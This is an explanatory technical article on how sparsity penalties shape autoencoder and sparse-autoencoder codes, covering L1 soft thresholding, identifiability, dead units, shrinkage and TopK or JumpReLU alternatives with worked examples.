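# Sparsity penalties in autoencoders: what they fix and do not fix in learned representations

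## Autoencoders, sparse codes and the problem of many equally good answers

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input. Its encoder turns an input, such as a small image or a row of measurements, into a list of numbers called the code, and its decoder turns the code back into an approximation of the input. Training adjusts both parts until the approximation is close, without specifying what the numbers in the code should stand for. Researchers then inspect the code, hoping that it reflects the structure of the data, such as edges in photographs or topics in a text.

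Many different codes let an autoencoder reconstruct its inputs equally well, so reconstruction quality alone can't be used to choose among them. One old, partial remedy is a sparsity penalty, a term added to the training loss that pushes the network to describe each input with only a few non-zero numbers.

### The training objective

Each element of the hidden layer is a unit, and the value that a unit takes on one input is its activation. The code z lists all the activations for an input x. In the common one-layer design that Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, sets out, the encoder multiplies the input by a matrix of weights, adds a fixed offset for each unit, and applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The decoder has no such function:

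z = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

The matrix D is the dictionary. Each of its columns belongs to one unit and goes by the name of atom. Decoding amounts to adding up atoms, each multiplied by its unit's activation, plus the offset c. Training then looks for the weights that make the following sum as small as possible on average over the data:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · penalty(z)

The left-hand term is the reconstruction loss, here the squared distance between the input and its reconstruction. λ sets how much reconstruction error to trade for a code with a lower sparsity penalty.

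Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) explain in *Representation Learning* that some restriction of this kind is necessary because the network can otherwise copy its input straight through. Early autoencoders prevented copying with a hidden layer narrower than the input. An overcomplete autoencoder has more hidden units than the input has dimensions, so it can copy the input perfectly without extracting anything from it. The penalty therefore has to prevent copying instead.

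Three measures of a code recur in this field. For the code (3, 0, 0.4, 0) they come out as follows.

| Measure | How to compute it | Value | Share due to the 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | count the non-zero activations | 2 | 50% |
| L1 | add up the absolute values | 3.4 | 12% |
| L2 | add up the squares, then take the square root | √9.16 ≈ 3.03 | 2% of the sum of squares |

Most people use "sparsity" to mean a low L0, the number of nonzero activations. But this count changes in jumps, and the usual training methods need a penalty that changes gradually. An L2 penalty, which by convention uses the squared L2 norm, does change gradually, but it barely penalizes small activations, so it leaves them small instead of removing them. L1 is the usual compromise because it is easy to compute and, unlike the squared L2, can push an activation to exactly zero.

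An L1 penalty also needs a constraint on the length of the atoms. Without one, the network could divide every activation by ten and multiply every atom by ten. The code above would become (0.3, 0, 0.04, 0), and its L1 would drop from 3.4 to 0.34, but the reconstruction would not change. Bengio and colleagues note that sparse coding therefore usually holds each atom to length one, and that the L1 penalty has no effect without such a constraint.

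### From natural images to language models

This way of learning a dictionary came out of research on vision. Simple cells in the primary visual cortex respond to an edge or bar at a particular place, angle and scale. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, asked whether a sparse description of natural scenes would produce the same selectivity. They minimized the sum of squared reconstruction error and a penalty on the coefficients, which correspond to an autoencoder's activations. They tried three penalties, including the absolute value, and got qualitatively similar results with all three.

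The main run used ten photographs of landscapes in the American northwest, cut into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and a dictionary of 192 atoms. After about 400,000 presentations, most of the atoms had become small oriented stripes, each confined to one part of the patch and tuned to one scale, much as simple cells are, although the cost function had no term for edges or orientation. The reconstruction error was 10% of the variance of the images.

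This method, sparse coding, has a decoder but no encoder in the usual sense. It finds the best code for each new image by running a separate optimisation, which is slow. In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), Olshausen and Field later examined the case where the code has more elements than the input has effective dimensions, so that atoms overlap and compete to represent the same piece of an image. A sparse autoencoder replaces the optimisation with a single pass through a trained encoder, which is faster but loses some of the competition between atoms.

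Sparse autoencoders appeared in the second half of the 2000s, mostly as building blocks for deep networks. Bengio and colleagues observed in their review that few papers on sparse autoencoders had yet used the L1 penalty, even though it seemed the most natural choice given its role in sparse coding. Some researchers pushed down the units' offsets instead. Others set a target for each unit's average activation, such as 0.05, and penalised departures from it. No one had carefully compared the variants.

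Interest in sparse autoencoders revived with large language models. These models represent each piece of text as a long vector of activations, and a single neuron often responds in several unrelated contexts, which makes it hard to interpret. One explanation is superposition: the model stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions, which does little harm as long as few features are present at once. If that is right, each activation vector is a sum of a few atoms from a large set, and a sparse autoencoder is a natural tool for finding those atoms. In this literature, SAE means a sparse autoencoder whose input x is the activation vector of another network. "Activation" can therefore refer to the SAE's input or to the values of the SAE's own units, which researchers usually call latents.

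The objective has barely changed since the 1990s. *Latent Terms* (2026), which applies SAEs to text-retrieval models, gives it as squared reconstruction error plus λ times the L1 norm of the code, though many recent SAEs enforce sparsity by other means. But researchers now read individual atoms as concepts and switch them on or off to steer a model's behaviour. Both uses depend on which atoms the SAE learns, so it matters whether another training run would have found the same ones.

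### What "sparse" describes

Sparse activations are different from sparse weights. A network has sparse weights if most of its connections are zero, and once it is trained, those connections are the same for every example. It has sparse activations if most of its units are inactive on any given example, and the inactive units vary between examples. A unit can be connected to every input dimension and still be inactive on almost all examples. The two properties can also occur together. Olshausen and Field penalized only the coefficients, but the atoms they obtained were close to zero over most of the image patch.

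There is a further ambiguity within sparse activations, since the phrase can describe an input that activates few units or a unit that few inputs activate. Neuroscientists speak of population sparseness in the former case and lifetime sparseness in the latter. Both can be scored with the same formula, which *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis* takes from Vinje and Gallant. For n non-negative responses r₁, …, rₙ it is

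S = [1 − (mean of r)² / (mean of r²)] / (1 − 1/n)

The score is 0 when all the responses are equal and 1 when only one is nonzero. Population sparseness applies the score to the responses of all the units to one input. For example, the code (3, 0, 0.4, 0) has a mean of 0.85 and a mean square of 2.29, so it scores about 0.91. Lifetime sparseness applies the score to the responses of one unit to all the inputs.

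If an input activates 2% of the units on average, then a unit is active on 2% of the inputs on average, because both figures come from the same table of zeros and non-zeros. Individual inputs and units can still differ widely from these averages. Suppose a layer has a hundred units, and all of them respond only to the same one input in a hundred. Each unit is rarely active, but that input activates the whole layer. If every input instead activates the same single unit, the code is as sparse as it can be for each input, but that unit is always active.

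The sparsity penalties of the 2000s set a target for each unit's average activation, which limits how active that unit is over many inputs. Today's L1 penalty on the code adds up activity across the units for one input, so it doesn't limit how often any particular unit is active.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied units that are active on more than a tenth of all tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads) in language-model SAEs whose codes are sparse overall. To test whether these frequent units were an accident of training, they removed the directions that the units covered from the language model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. Almost no frequent units formed. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of rarer units, the frequent ones came back. This is fairly good evidence that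 the language model itself contains signals that are nearly always on, such as a token's position in the text, and that an SAE can represent them while keeping few units active per input.

### The same output from a different code

The basic difficulty appears even in an autoencoder with two inputs, two units, no ReLU and no penalty. The inputs might be temperature and rainfall, each measured as a departure from its average. If the encoder and decoder both copy what they receive, the input (2, 0) gives the code (2, 0), and the first unit tracks temperature alone.

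Now rotate every code by 30 degrees. This multiplies the code by the matrix R with rows (0.87, −0.5) and (0.5, 0.87), and turns (2, 0) into (1.73, 1). Then rotate the decoder back, by replacing D with DRᵀ, where Rᵀ is the reverse rotation. The atoms, which were (1, 0) and (0, 1), become (0.87, −0.5) and (0.5, 0.87). The new reconstruction is

1.73 · (0.87, −0.5) + 1 · (0.5, 0.87) = (2, 0)

apart from rounding. The same holds for every input and every angle, because RᵀR leaves any code as it was. The output is identical, but each unit now responds to a blend of temperature and rainfall, and someone who looked only at the reconstruction error could not tell the two networks apart.

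A narrower hidden layer does not solve this problem. A linear autoencoder trained on squared error finds the same subspace as principal component analysis (PCA), the standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most. But Bengio and colleagues point out that the autoencoder's atoms need not be perpendicular or in any meaningful order within that subspace.

The rotation leaves the L2 norm of the code at 2, so an L2 penalty is unchanged. The L1 norm rises from 2 to 2.73 and the L0 from 1 to 2. On this input, at least, an L1 or L0 penalty therefore favours the unit that tracks temperature alone.

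Here, a symmetry is a change to the weights or the code that leaves the training objective unchanged. The 30-degree rotation is a symmetry of the reconstruction loss, and it remains one with an added L2 penalty but generally not with an added L1 penalty. Reordering the units, by shuffling the entries of the code and the columns of the dictionary in the same way, is a symmetry under all three measures. Four units have 24 equivalent orderings, and it doesn't matter which one training produces.

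Rotation and renaming are network symmetries. They come from the architecture, in which the decoder can undo what happened in the hidden layer, and they exist whatever the data look like. A data symmetry has a different origin. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, define it through the probability distribution μ of the inputs. A family of transformations is a symmetry of the data if

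μ(gA) = μ(A)

for every transformation g in the family and every set A of inputs. In words, the transformed set is exactly as probable as the original one. A collection of pictures in which every orientation is equally common has this property under rotation.

If pictures appear equally often at every angle, an autoencoder can change its codes without changing its average reconstruction error. It can give each picture the code that previously belonged to a rotated version of it, then rotate the decoder's output back to match. This works if the error measure is unaffected by rotation, as squared distance is. The rotation applies to the pictures, and the hidden layer need not rotate. This freedom would disappear if upright pictures became more common than tilted ones, but the hidden units could still be renamed whatever the data.

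### Sparse, unique, correct

A code is identifiable if the data and the objective determine it, up to the order of the units and, where activations can be negative, their signs. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) consider two SAEs of the same design, trained independently on unlimited data from the same source. The design is nearly identifiable if some reordering of the units, with sign changes where necessary, makes the two dictionaries close and also makes the two codes close on almost every input. The condition includes the codes because similar dictionaries do not guarantee similar codes.

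Whether a learned code is sparse, whether it is unique and whether it is correct are therefore separate questions, where "correct" means that its units match the factors that generated the data. A code can have some of these properties without having all of them. For example, suppose the atoms are (1, 0, 1), (−1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 1) and (0, −1, 1), each divided by √2 to give it length one. The input (0, 0, √2) is the sum of the first two atoms and also the sum of the last two. The codes (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) are therefore both sparse and both reconstruct the input perfectly. Each has an L0 of 2 and an L1 of 2, so neither penalty distinguishes between them.

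Conversely, PCA can give a unique answer and still miss the structure that distinguishes a photograph from noise. As long as the variances along its directions all differ, the data determine those directions, apart from their signs, without any help from sparsity. But when Olshausen and Field applied PCA to patches of natural scenes, the resulting patterns spread over the whole patch, and most resembled no known cell in the cortex. They got identical-looking patterns from artificial noise that had the same balance of coarse and fine detail as the photographs but none of their edges.

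Checking sparsity takes one pass over the data, and checking uniqueness takes a second training run. Checking correctness is harder because it requires knowing the true factors, and nobody knows them for the activations of a language model. Nelson and colleagues therefore treat agreement between runs as a precondition for correctness. Two runs that disagree substantially cannot both be correct, although two runs that agree may share a mistake. Direct tests of correctness need data built from known components. Olshausen and Field ran three such tests in 1996, on images they had assembled from sparse sets of single pixels, of gratings, and of overlapping striped patches. In each test, the algorithm started from random atoms and recovered the components used to build the images.

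## How an L1 penalty drives activations to exactly zero

A code with a single entry is enough to see why an L1 penalty can set an activation to exactly zero, while a squared L2 penalty only shrinks it.

### One activation and one atom

Take a dictionary with one atom d of length one. The activation that best reconstructs an input x is a = d · x, the dot product of the atom and the input. Any other value z adds (a − z)² to the squared error, so with an L1 penalty the best activation is the z that minimises

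½(a − z)² + λ|z|

The factor ½ only changes the scale of λ. Without it, the threshold in what follows would be λ/2 instead of λ.

For positive z, the slope of this cost is z − a + λ, which is zero at z = a − λ. This value is positive only if a > λ. For negative z, the same reasoning gives z = a + λ, which requires a < −λ.

This leaves the values of a between −λ and λ. Here the minimum is at z = 0, where |z| has a corner and therefore no single slope. Mathematicians use the subgradient instead, which is the set of slopes of all straight lines that touch the graph at that point and never rise above it. For |z| at zero, the set contains every number from −1 to 1. Zero is the minimum if some number s in this set satisfies −a + λs = 0, and one does exactly when |a| ≤ λ. The three cases combine into one formula:

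z = sign(a) · max(|a| − λ, 0)

This is soft thresholding, which *Optimization with Sparsity-Inducing Penalties* (2011) derives in the same way. If the penalty is ½λz² instead, the solution is z = a/(1 + λ), which is zero only if a is zero. With λ = 0.5, the two penalties give the following results.

| Best activation without a penalty | With the L1 penalty | With the squared L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|
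| 3 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.267 |

In the lower row, as z rises from zero, the reconstruction term initially falls by 0.4 per unit of z. The L1 penalty rises by 0.5 per unit, so any increase would raise the total loss and the activation stays at zero. The squared L2 penalty barely rises near zero, so a small enough increase in z always lowers the total loss. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014) describes the squared L2 penalty as a force that can be arbitrarily strong for large activations but fades close to zero.

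The upper row shows that the L1 penalty also lowers an activation that should have been 3. This underestimation, called shrinkage, has led to several alternative penalties, which the next section covers.

If activations can't be negative, soft thresholding reduces to max(a − λ, 0), which is ReLU(a − λ). A ReLU unit therefore computes the best activation exactly if its encoder weights equal its atom, its bias is −λ, and no other atom overlaps with its own.

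### The diamond

The same result can be shown geometrically. Penalizing the L1 norm gives the same code as capping the norm at a suitable limit. With two activations and a limit of 2.5, the allowed codes fill a diamond whose corners lie on the axes, at 2.5 and −2.5.

Suppose the two atoms are perpendicular and the best code without a penalty is (3, 0.4). The reconstruction error depends only on the distance from that point, so the best code in the diamond is the nearest one, the corner (2.5, 0). A limit on the L2 norm instead restricts codes to a disc, whose nearest point lies on the line from the origin to (3, 0.4). Both activations therefore shrink by the same factor, and neither reaches zero. A disc of radius 2.02 gives (2, 0.267), as in the table.

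*Geometry of Sparsity-Inducing Norms* (2025) recounts that the statistician Robert Tibshirani used this picture in 1996 to explain why an L1 penalty produces zeros in regression. The picture shows only a tendency toward zeros. For example, if the best code without a penalty were (3, 2), an L1 penalty with λ = 0.5 would give (2.5, 1.5), which lies on a flat edge of a larger diamond and has no zeros.

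L1 is a natural substitute for L0. The codes whose entries have absolute values summing to at most one form a diamond. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) proves that this diamond is the smallest convex shape containing every code that has at most one non-zero entry, with that entry between −1 and 1. Because the L1 penalty is convex, a downhill search for the best code with a fixed dictionary cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one.

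### When atoms overlap

When the atoms are perpendicular, each activation can be thresholded separately. An overcomplete dictionary has more atoms than input dimensions, so its atoms can't all be perpendicular, and the best value of one activation depends on the others.

Daubechies, Defrise and De Mol (2003), in *An iterative thresholding algorithm for linear inverse problems with a sparsity constraint*, solved this problem by repeating the one-activation step. Starting from any code, each round of iterative soft thresholding does three things:

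1. Decode the current code and subtract the result from the input, which leaves the residual x − Dz.
2. Take the dot product of each atom with the residual, multiply it by a step size η, and add it to that atom's activation.
3. Soft-threshold every activation, with ηλ as the threshold.

To derive these steps, Daubechies and her co-authors added a term to the objective that is zero at the current code and positive everywhere else. This term cancels the products between different activations, so the objective splits into a separate problem for each activation. They proved that the codes converge to a minimum of the original objective if the step size η times the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD is below one. With a squared L2 penalty, the third step becomes division by a constant, and small activations again stay above zero.

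This example applies the method to two overlapping atoms, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), with dot product 0.6. The input is (3, 0), three times the first atom. With λ = 0.5, η = 0.5 and a starting code of zeros, the activations change as follows.

| Round | First activation | Second activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 1.68 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 1.91 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 2.20 | 0.18 |
| 7 | 2.37 | 0.002 |
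| 8 | 2.44 | 0 |
| limit | 2.5 | 0 |

The second atom activates at first because it points partly in the direction of the input. As the first atom's activation grows, it accounts for more of the input and leaves less for the second atom to reconstruct. By the eighth round, the second atom's activation is exactly zero.

A sparse autoencoder must reach this answer in one pass. If its encoder took the dot product of each atom with the input and subtracted 0.5, it would produce the code (2.5, 1.3), which decodes to (3.28, 1.04) instead of (3, 0). Training can do better because the encoder's weights need not equal the atoms. For example, the weights (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), with both biases at −0.5, give (2.5, 0). This works because a matrix can separate two atoms in two dimensions. When there are more atoms than dimensions, no matrix can undo every possible mixture.

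Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, treat SAE training as learning to approximate the iterative solution in one pass. LISTA, an intermediate option, turns a fixed number of iterations into network layers and trains their weights. Chaudhry et al. consider that such deep encoders require too much computation for large language models. They argue that a single layer performs worst when atoms are nearly parallel, because a small change in the input can then greatly change the best code.

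### How training silences a unit

In a ReLU autoencoder, the zeros come from the flat part of the ReLU. The penalty's role is to push units into it. Let p = w · x + b be a unit's pre-activation, the number that enters the ReLU, and let r be the residual x − x̂. If p is positive, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the unit's bias and encoder weights by

Δb = η(d · r − λ)

Δw = η(d · r − λ)x

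The quantity d · r is the rate at which the reconstruction error would fall if the unit became more active. When it exceeds λ, a gradient step increases the unit's response to this input. When it is smaller than λ, the step lowers the bias and moves the weights away from the input, so the pre-activation drops by η(λ − d · r)(1 + ‖x‖²).

For example, let p = 0.015, d · r = 0.1, λ = 0.5, η = 0.01 and ‖x‖² = 4. The step lowers p by 0.02, to −0.005, so the ReLU outputs exactly zero. Under the squared L2 penalty, λ would be multiplied by the activation, giving a gradient term of only 0.0075. This is smaller than d · r, so the same unit would have become more active. A ReLU network can still produce zeros under an L2 penalty, or under no penalty, wherever a pre-activation is negative, but the L2 penalty does little to push a barely active unit's pre-activation below zero.

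Arpit, Zhou and colleagues (2016) studied the role of the bias in *Why Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn Sparse Representation?*, well before SAEs were applied to language models. They considered data with a mean of zero, for which a unit without a bias also has an average pre-activation of zero throughout training. Such a unit can be rarely active only if a few large positive values balance many small negative ones, and limits on the size of the weights restrict how far this can go. A bias can lower the unit's pre-activations on all inputs together. Arpit and colleagues proved that a penalty lowers the average pre-activation at each step if its effect on the bias outweighs that of the reconstruction term.

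Lowering the pre-activation moves a unit's activation toward zero only if the activation function levels off at zero on the negative side. ReLU, softplus (a smooth version of ReLU) and the sigmoid all level off at zero, but of these only ReLU outputs exact zeros. The hyperbolic tangent and maxout, which outputs the largest of several weighted sums, do not level off at zero, so the theory gives no guarantee for them.

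Experiments on handwritten digits and small patches of colour photographs, with 1,000 hidden units, mostly supported the theory. Contractive autoencoders penalise the code's sensitivity to small changes in the input. With ReLU units and weights of fixed length, they did not become sparser as the penalty grew. The theory predicted this, because the penalty does not push a ReLU unit's bias up or down. Denoising autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct clean inputs from corrupted ones, did become sparser, although the simplified theory predicted that they would not. Arpit and colleagues traced this mismatch with the theory to a term that averages to zero over all possible corruptions but not over the limited sample used in training.

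### Dead units

When p is negative, the ReLU's slope is zero, so the unit's encoder weights and bias receive no gradient from that input. Its atom receives none either, because that gradient is proportional to the activation. This does no harm if the unit fires on other inputs and can learn from those. If p is negative on every input, the unit is dead. It contributes nothing to any reconstruction, and its own parameters receive no gradient that could revive it.

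An L1 penalty can kill a unit early in training, when its atom still points in a more or less random direction and reduces the error so little that the penalty outweighs the benefit each time the unit fires. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (February 2024) describes this as a constant struggle in training sparse autoencoders. Its account is a hypothesis with some experimental support, published as an informal research note.

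Other units are dead before the first training step. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, split the untrained pre-activation into two parts:

w · x = w · μ + w · (x − μ)

Here μ is the mean input. The part w · μ is the same for every input, and if it is strongly negative, no input can make the unit fire. The share of units in this position depends on γ, the length of the mean divided by the overall spread of the inputs around it. For 100,000 inputs, the predicted share is

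Φ(−4.26/γ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is about one unit in 100,000 when γ is 1 and about 30% when γ is 8, and it approaches half as γ grows. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the measured share. The formula does not fit every layer exactly, partly because real inputs include more extreme values than it assumes, and these wake some units that it counts as dead.

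These SAEs could revive such units only through the learned offset that their encoders subtract from every input. Units that are still alive can train this offset, and as it approaches the mean, pre-activations that were stuck below zero can rise. But this is slow when γ is large, and when Simon and colleagues froze the offset, the units stayed dead. Starting with the mean already subtracted cut the share of dead units at initialisation from 83% to almost none for the protein model ESM3, and from 98% to under 5% for AlphaFold3. Most of these SAEs limited the number of active units directly instead of using an L1 penalty, so some units were dead because others always had larger pre-activations. But the argument about negative pre-activations applies to any ReLU encoder.

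Units that are alive at initialisation can still die during training. Norton (2026), in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, trained small SAEs on the language model GPT-2 after raising the ratio of mean to spread to four and eight times its natural value. Most of the units that ended up dead were alive when training began, and most of those died within the first 50 steps. Simon et al. also found that a large sparsity penalty or learning rate could kill such units, but their formula does not cover those deaths.

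Overlap between atoms may also contribute. Chaudhry and her co-authors built artificial data from 1,024 atoms in 256 dimensions, with 16 atoms active at a time. When the atoms had little in common, every SAE design they tried worked reasonably well. When the atoms shared a large common component, an SAE that kept only the 16 largest activations ended with 97.7% of its units dead, compared with 40.9% for their own design, which combines an adjustable L1 penalty with an L2 penalty. This links overlap to dead units, but it is only indirect evidence for their claim that L1 itself is at fault, because the comparison was not with a plain L1 penalty.

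Most remedies give dead units a gradient from another source. One common method adds a loss term that trains them to reconstruct the part of the input that the live units fail to reconstruct. In *Explanations that Transfer* (2026), a study of medical search, this method reduced the average number of dead units in one SAE from 2,713 to 38 out of 9,216. In *Circuits Updates* (2025), Anthropic reported adopting a small penalty that acts only on units that don't fire, and setting the initial biases so that each unit fires at a chosen rate.

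Published rates of dead units are hard to compare because researchers can check only a limited number of inputs, and that number varies. In 2024, Anthropic counted a unit as dead if it had not fired for 10 million samples. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) used one million, and some of the units it counted as dead did fire occasionally, but too rarely to be caught in that many samples. A unit for a very rare feature could be counted as dead for the same reason.

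### The scaling loophole

So far the atoms have had a fixed length. Without this constraint, the autoencoder could lower its L1 penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the atoms to match. A ReLU encoder could do this exactly, because dividing a unit's weights and bias by a positive number c divides its output by c on every input. As c grew, the penalty would approach zero, but the L0 would stay the same because every non-zero activation would remain non-zero. The objective would then have no minimum, and λ would no longer control sparsity.

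The standard repair is to keep every atom at length one, which Chaudhry and her co-authors do by rescaling the atoms after each training step. Arpit and his co-authors used the same matrix for the encoder and the decoder, which also blocks the exchange because shrinking the encoder's weights shrinks the atoms too. They still recommended a fixed length, because without one the sparsity of some of their autoencoders responded unpredictably to changes in the penalty.

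Weight decay, which adds a charge for large weights, can also close the loophole, provided that it applies to the decoder. On the encoder alone it would make matters worse, since dividing the encoder's weights by c would lower both charges. But decay on the decoder also changes what the L1 penalty rewards. Suppose a unit would have an average activation of m if its atom had length one. If the atom instead has length c, and the decay charges β times the squared length, the unit costs

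λm/c + βc²

This is smallest when c³ = λm/(2β), and its minimum value is proportional to m^(2/3). Doubling a unit's average activation then raises that minimum by only about 59%, so heavily used units are penalized less in proportion to their activation, unlike under the plain L1 penalty.

A third repair leaves the atoms free and multiplies each activation by the length of its atom before adding it to the penalty:

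λ · Σ |zᵢ| · ‖dᵢ‖

An activation of 3 with an atom of length one has a penalty of 3λ. Rescaling with c = 10 reduces the activation to 0.3 and increases the atom's length to ten, so the penalty is still 3λ. Because rescaling no longer lowers the penalty, it is now a harmless symmetry of the whole objective.

Anthropic introduced this version of the penalty in the April 2024 *Circuits Updates*, where it replaced the requirement that atoms have length one. The team judged it their most important change since their previous published method, and fewer than 1% of units were dead at the end of training. They had also changed several other things without testing each one separately, so the low rate can't be credited to the new penalty alone. After training, they divide each atom by its length and multiply the unit's encoder weights and bias by that length. This restores atoms of length one without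 changing the autoencoder's output.

### Sparse codes and silent units

Even with the scale under control, a low L0 does not mean that all the units are in use. If 980 of an autoencoder's 1,000 units are dead and the other 20 are active on every input, the L0 is 20 and the average activity is 2%, the same as if each input activated a different set of 20. But the network with dead units is effectively a dense autoencoder with 20 units, and you can't learn anything about an input from which units are active.

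Arpit et al. reserved the term "sparse distributed representation" for codes in which all units are used but few are active at once, so they tracked dead units alongside average activity. In their denoising autoencoders with fixed-length weights, the number of dead units began to rise only when average activity had fallen to about 5%. Until then, sparsity increased because live units fired more selectively.

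The opposite extreme occurs in untrained SAEs that keep a fixed number of activations per input. Simon and her co-authors showed that when the mean input is very large compared with the spread, these SAEs keep the same units active on every input. If they keep 64 of 8,192 units, each code has exactly the intended L0 of 64, but the other 99.2% of the units are dead.

An autoencoder can have few dead units and still have many that contribute little. Chaudhry and colleagues trained SAEs on the language model Pythia 70M, keeping 128 of 4,096 activations per input. Only 12% of the units were dead, but the most active tenth accounted for 86% of the total activation.

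## Shrinkage, and penalties that count units instead of charging for size

An L1 penalty grows with the size of every activation, although its purpose is to limit how many units are active. This causes shrinkage, because soft thresholding subtracts λ from the activation of every unit that stays active. With λ = 0.5, an activation that should be 3 shrinks by 17%, and one that should be 0.6 shrinks by 83%. A smaller λ doesn't solve the problem, because setting an activation of 0.4 to zero requires a λ of at least 0.4, which also subtracts at least 0.4 from every activation that remains.

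### Measuring the bias

Wright and Sharkey (2024), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, worked out the simplest case by hand. A single feature is either absent or present with strength g, and the loss is the squared error divided by the input dimension d, plus c times the L1 norm. The best activation is then

g − cd/2

however often the feature occurs. They also trained SAEs on Pythia 70M, whose activation vectors have 512 dimensions, with c = 0.002. At those settings the formula predicts a loss of about 0.51 per active unit, and any feature weaker than that would vanish.

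In five of the model's six layers, the SAE's output was on average 84% to 89% as long as its input. Wright and Sharkey then froze the encoder, so that the same units stayed active, and retrained the decoder and one scale factor per unit without a penalty. This reduced the squared error by 9%. Replacing the original activations with an SAE's output makes the language model's predictions worse, and the retraining removed 24% of that damage. When they retrained the encoder instead, the codes became far less sparse.

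The formula was less accurate for individual units. It predicts that how often a unit fires makes no difference to its gain from retraining, but units that fired more often gained more (the correlation between gain and log frequency was 0.57). So a fixed deduction from each activation is only part of what happens in a trained SAE.

Output length is also an imperfect measure of shrinkage, because an SAE that misses some features produces shorter outputs even if it gets all the others right. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) proposed an alternative to the L1 design in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. Its preprint, *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), measures shrinkage with the relative reconstruction bias γ, the number that minimizes the squared error when all the outputs are divided by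 it. If the only activation is 2.5 and should be 3, γ is 0.83. If the code is (3, 0) and should be (3, 0.4), with perpendicular atoms, γ is 1. On a one-layer language model, γ was below 1 for SAEs with an L1 penalty and fell further as λ rose.

The size of the bias depends on the data. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) trained SAEs on models that play board games and found that γ was around 0.98 for chess but around 0.80 for Othello. The paper also tested p-annealing as a remedy. This method penalizes the sum of |z|ᵖ and lowers p from 1 during training, which gradually moves the penalty from L1 towards a count of active units. It reduced the bias about as well as the gated design did.

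Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested the activations in a small artificial model that squeezes 32 features into 8 dimensions. Bal kept each SAE's active units and atoms fixed and adjusted only the activations to minimise the error. With about four active units per input, the L1 SAE's activations rose by 22.5% on average, and its squared error fell by 91%. For an SAE that kept only the four largest activations, the error fell by 65% but the average activation hardly changed (−0.05%), so its activations had been imprecise but not systematically too small.

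### Logarithmic penalties and firing targets

One old alternative to L1 is the sum of log(1 + h²) over the activations h, which Olshausen and Field used for sparse coding. Bengio and colleagues call it the Student-t penalty and describe it as closely related to L1. Its slope is 2h/(1 + h²), which is greatest at h = 1 and falls for larger activations, so strong units shrink less than they would under L1. But the slope is also close to zero for very small activations, so the penalty leaves weak units slightly active, as the squared L2 penalty does. Training needs only ordinary gradient descent, but the penalty isn't convex, so the search for the best code can get stuck in a poor local minimum.

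A variant, log(|h| + ε) with a small constant ε, is steep near zero and separates active units from inactive ones. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared it with L1 on images of handwritten digits. The L1 activations ranged continuously from large to tiny, while the logarithmic penalty left a clear gap between the two groups.

Some early sparse autoencoders, as mentioned earlier, set a firing target ρ for each unit's average activation r. The units usually have sigmoid outputs, which lie between 0 and 1. The charge for missing the target is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

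ρ log(ρ/r) + (1 − ρ) log((1 − ρ)/(1 − r))

With a target of 0.05, the penalty is zero for a unit whose average activation r is 0.05, 0.094 when r is 0.2, and 0.041 when r is 0.01. The penalty grows without limit as r approaches zero, which discourages dead units. L1 has no such safeguard. But training must estimate r from a batch of inputs, so the gradient for one input depends on the others.

Like any limit on average use, this penalty does not control how many units are active on a single input. If every unit outputs 0.05 on every input, the layer meets the target exactly, but its codes contain no zeros.

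### Keeping only the largest activations

TopK SAEs drop the penalty and train only to minimise reconstruction error. The encoder computes all the pre-activations, keeps the k largest, and sets the rest to zero, so k fixes the L0. JumpReLU SAEs instead give each unit a threshold θ, leaving its pre-activation unchanged if it exceeds θ and setting it to zero otherwise.

The table applies these rules to the pre-activations (3, 1.2, 0.4, 0.1). The atoms in this example are perpendicular and have length one, so using the pre-activations as the activations would reconstruct the input exactly.

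| Rule | Code | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty, λ = 0.5 | (2.5, 0.7, 0, 0) | 0.67 |
| log(1 + h²) penalty, λ = 0.5 | (2.67, 0.72, 0.20, 0.05) | 0.37 |
| TopK, k = 2 | (3, 1.2, 0, 0) | 0.17 |
| JumpReLU, θ = 1 | (3, 1.2, 0, 0) | 0.17 |

L1, TopK and JumpReLU choose the same two units, but only L1 shrinks their activations. That shrinkage accounts for 0.5 of L1's error of 0.67.

TopK and JumpReLU give different results on other inputs. For the pre-activations (2, 1.5, 1.3, 0.2), JumpReLU keeps three units and TopK still keeps two. TopK has to use the same number of units for a simple input as for a complicated one, which Lu and colleagues suggest limits its accuracy on language-model activations. TopK does close the scaling loophole, since dividing all the activations by ten doesn't change which are largest and there is no penalty to reduce. It also removes λ, which, as *Improving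 Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) points out, needs careful tuning in penalty-based SAEs.

The main drawback of TopK is dead units. A unit outside the top k for a given input gets no gradient from that input, so a unit that is never in the top k stops learning. Most TopK SAEs therefore need the extra loss term for dead units described earlier.

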